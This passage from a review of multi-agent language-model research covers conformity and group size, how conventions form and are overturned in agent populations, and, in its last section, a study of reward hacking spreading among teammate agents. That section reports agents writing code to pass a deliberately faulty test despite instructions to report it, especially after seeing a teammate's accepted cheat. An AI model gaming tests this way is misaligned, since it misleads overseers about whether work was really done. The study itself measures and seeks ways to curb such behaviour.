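where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β measures how strongly agents follow the majority. If 60% of the group favour A, m is 0.2. With β = 2, the next agent chooses A 69% of the time, so the majority tends to grow. With β = 0.8, it does so only 58% of the time, and the majority tends to shrink. The group can reach a lasting agreement only if β is above 1.

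De Marzo and Castellano found that β fell as groups grew, so each model had a critical group size above which agents could not, in practice, reach agreement. This size was larger for more capable models, and for the best ones it exceeded the 150 to 300 people typical of informal human groups. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the limit to perception. Agents recognise a 75% majority in a list of any length, but a slim majority is harder for them to recognise in a long list.

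The limit may not apply to every model. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured β for three models in groups of 20 to 500 agents and found that β stayed about the same or rose slightly as groups grew.

### How conventions form and change

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied conventions in groups where no agent sees everyone else. Agents from a population of 24 copies of a model were paired at random, and each picked one of ten letters. They gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent had a record of its last five games but was not told that it belonged to a group. With three of the four models tested, the whole population was using one letter by the 15th round. Populations of up to 200 also reached agreement at a similar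 speed.

The agents' choice of letter was biased. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, copies of Llama 3.1 had no significant preference in their first game but chose M 56% of the time by their third. The bias depended on the earlier games. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 85% of the time, but when the letters in that history were swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Other-play trains agents to avoid this kind of asymmetry.

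Once a population had settled on one letter, Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other. The share of these agents needed to convert everyone ranged from 2% (one agent among 48) to 67%, depending on the language model and on which letter the population had been using. As in Young's model, some conventions were much easier to displace than others.

Group size also affects which convention a group adopts. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words after every possible history, then used these probabilities to simulate populations of many sizes. In small groups, early chance matches could decide the outcome. Larger groups chose the favoured word more often, and above a certain size every group that reached agreement chose it. That size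 ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

A group can also favour a different convention from the one its members favour individually. For one pair of words, single Llama agents preferred the first, but groups of six or more usually settled on the second. Tests with one or two agents could therefore predict the wrong convention for a larger team. But if a large population always reaches the same convention, the designer of an agent that will join it could use simulation to find that convention in advance.

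Critics object that the models might be repeating descriptions of such experiments from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the populations developed preferences that their members did not have at first, and that small committed groups could overturn conventions. Each population consisted of copies of one model, so the experiments show how agents adapt to one another but do not test how they adapt to unfamiliar partners.

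### How cheating spreads between teammates

Agents can also pick up bad habits from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. He told them not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to report any task they could not complete. Over 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, mostly copies of GPT-5.6 Luna, he measured how often they cheated to pass the faulty test.

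Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, they could read code their teammates had submitted earlier. They cheated 94% of the time after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, and 4% of the time after seeing only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated too. Models responded differently, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

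Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see six neighbours' code. He planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. The record did not label any code as accepted or rejected. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

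Some of this cheating probably had other causes. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the test and saw no one cheat, 14% still cheated. Team size alone made little difference. Among agents with no earlier submissions to look at, none of 155 cheated in teams of 7, and 2 of 159 cheated in teams of 256.

But in a larger team, it is more likely that at least one agent will cheat unprompted. If each agent has a 2% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one cheats is 11% among six neighbours and 99% among 255 teammates. A record that everyone can read would therefore almost always contain an example of cheating for others to copy.

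Warnings from honest agents could slow the spread of cheating. When the planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of the other agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% when they stayed silent. In a smaller experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when there was no warning, 12 when there was one and 2 when there were two. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted a cheat, and 82% of agents then cheated even after reading a warning. The agents were all copies of one model, so the experiment does not show whether teammates built on a different model would have stopped the cheating from spreading.
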